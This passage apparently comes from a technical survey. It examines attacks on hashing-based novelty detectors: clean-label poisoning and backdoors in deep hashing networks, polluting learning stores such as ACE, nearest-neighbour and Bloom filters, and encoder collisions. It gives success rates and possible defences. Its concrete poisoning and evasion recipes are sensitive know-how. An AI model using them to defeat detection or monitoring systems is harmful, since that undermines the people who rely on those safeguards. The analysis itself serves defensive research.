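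An attacker can also tamper with the training data. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an unaltered picture, the trigger, and a class that the trigger should resemble. The attacker uses a substitute network to find how training would change if the trigger carried that class's label. The attacker then slightly alters pictures that really belong to the class, so that training on them has nearly the same effect. The altered pictures are hard to spot because their labels are still correct.

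On a hundred ImageNet classes, altering 65 pictures, or 0.05% of the training set, was enough for the attack to work. It counted as a success when more than 30% of the 40 closest results came from the chosen class, and it succeeded for 78.2% and 82.6% of triggers on two hashing methods. Ordinary retrieval accuracy changed by half a point or less. Giving a detector a larger k may not help much, because in one CIFAR-10 test the success rate fell only from 67.6% to 53.2% when more than 90% of the results had to come from the chosen class. The attack was less reliable when the attacker didn't know the network's design, with success rates from 16% to 88%.

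Li and colleagues suggest three defences but did not test them. Engineers could cluster the pictures' features to find altered ones, add noise to the training pictures or crop them, or train several networks on random subsets. Noise and cropping may reduce accuracy, and networks trained on small subsets may perform poorly.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DarkHash*, consider an attacker who downloads a trained hashing network, retrains its last layers and uploads the result for others to use. The retraining uses 2,000 unrelated pictures, a tenth of them with a small coloured patch in one corner. It moves the codes of the patched pictures towards one class and keeps the other codes nearly unchanged.

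Across 120 combinations of network, hashing method, code length and dataset, the attack's mean average precision averaged 80% and ranged from 42% to almost 100%. In 30 of these combinations, the unrelated pictures and the original data both came from ImageNet. Excluding those 30, the average was 78%. In a smaller test, retraining on random noise still gave between 43% and 61%.

The attacker can't choose which of the original classes the patched pictures will resemble, and finds out only by trying. This hardly matters if the goal is to suppress a novelty alarm, since any normal class will do. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether patched pictures of novel objects would be close enough to stored examples to fall within a detector's threshold.

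Retraining on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and three detection methods failed to find it. All of these defences came from work on classifiers. Removing 60% of one network's parameters left the attack at 52%, while ordinary retrieval fell from 65% to 49%. At 70%, the attack fell to 12%, but ordinary retrieval fell to 31%. Engineers can avoid this risk by training the hashing network themselves, which requires data and computing time. They can also use random hyperplanes, which no training data can influence. However, random codes usually need more bits, and the encoder that supplies the features can still contain a backdoor.

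### Polluting a store that learns in use

If a detector adds new inputs to its store, an attacker can manipulate it without knowing the encoder or the hash functions. Under Luo and Shrivastava's update rule, each copy of an input adds 1 to that input's counter in every array, so m copies raise its score by m. The copies also change the mean that sets the threshold.

Take the ACE store with 9,000 highway and 1,000 tunnel pictures again, where the mean score is 1,402 and the margin α is 410. Suppose an attacker adds m copies of a novel picture whose counters all stood at 0. Its score becomes m, and the new mean is

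(10,000 · 1,402 + m²) / (10,000 + m).

With α unchanged, the picture passes after about 950 copies, when the threshold has fallen from 992 to about 953. At 20 pictures a second, this takes 48 seconds. If the pictures are only similar, with 20 degrees between any two of them, the attacker needs about 4,700 pictures, which take about four minutes. The table compares this detector with others that add every input to their store.

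| Store | Exposures needed to make a novel input look familiar |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 10 | 10 |
| ACE, in this example | About 950 |
| Ordinary Bloom filter | 1 |
| Fruit-fly filter, δ = 0.2 | 1, which lowers the novelty score from 1 to 0.2 |

ACE is harder to pollute than a nearest-neighbour store with a small k, because the number of copies an attacker must insert grows with the amount of normal data instead of staying at k. But engineers can delete bad keys from a nearest-neighbour store without the log that ACE needs.

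If the detector stores only inputs that pass, an attacker can still expand its boundary gradually. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 passes anything within 20 degrees of a key, and the input the attacker wants to pass is 80 degrees from the closest key. The attacker first submits inputs 20, 40 and 60 degrees along the way. Each passes and becomes a key, and the last is close enough to the target input for it to pass. With k = 10, the attacker needs ten inputs at each of these angles, or 30 in all, if at least ten normal keys lie close together at the start.

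Adding familiar inputs to the store can also cause harm. If someone adds 3,000 copies of one highway picture to the ACE store, the mean rises and, with α still at 410, lifts the threshold to about 2,070. Other highway pictures then score about 2,050, so ACE flags all of them. This can also happen without an attacker, because a car that waits in front of the same view for two and a half minutes records 3,000 nearly identical pictures. A nearest-neighbour detector is much less sensitive to such copies. If engineers reset its threshold to the 95th percentile of the stored scores, the 3,000 copies raise the false alarm rate on the original 10,000 pictures from 5% to 6.5%.

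A store that discards old inputs has a related weakness. If it keeps only the latest million inputs, a steady stream of one kind of picture replaces everything else in about 14 hours, and all other normal inputs then look novel.

An attacker who knows a Bloom filter's hash functions can fill it faster than ordinary data would. A filter with ten bits per item and seven hash functions has about half its bits cleared when random items fill it to its planned capacity, because these items often pick bits that earlier ones have already cleared. If an attacker chooses items that each clear seven new bits, the same number of items clears 70% of the bits, and the share of new items that look familiar rises from 0.8% to 0.7⁷, or 8.2%. Secret hash functions prevent the attacker from choosing such items in advance, but not from adding many random ones.

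The most direct defence is to check new inputs before they enter the store. In the earlier example with a million inputs, the detector flags about 50,600, and a person who needs ten seconds for each would spend 140 hours checking them. Engineers can reduce the work by admitting only a few inputs from each drive or user, or by rejecting near-duplicates of existing keys. Both rules slow down an attacker, but they also make the detector adapt more slowly to real changes. Rejecting near-duplicates also distorts ACE's score, which depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

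### Collisions in the encoder

None of these defences helps if a novel input has the same feature vector as a normal one, because neither a hash function nor a distance check can then distinguish them, as with feature collapse. Liang and colleagues came close to this with X-rays that they matched to ordinary photographs. Adding noise to the answers and limiting queries don't stop an attacker who can compute the features with a public encoder, because that attacker never needs to query the detector. Vetting doesn't help either, because the matching key comes from a genuine normal input.

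Hash-level defences therefore matter most where the encoder is not the easier target. This is the case for detectors without an encoder, such as ACE applied directly to traffic records. It is also the case for stores that are updated during use, because an attacker can pollute them with ordinary inputs, without computing gradients.
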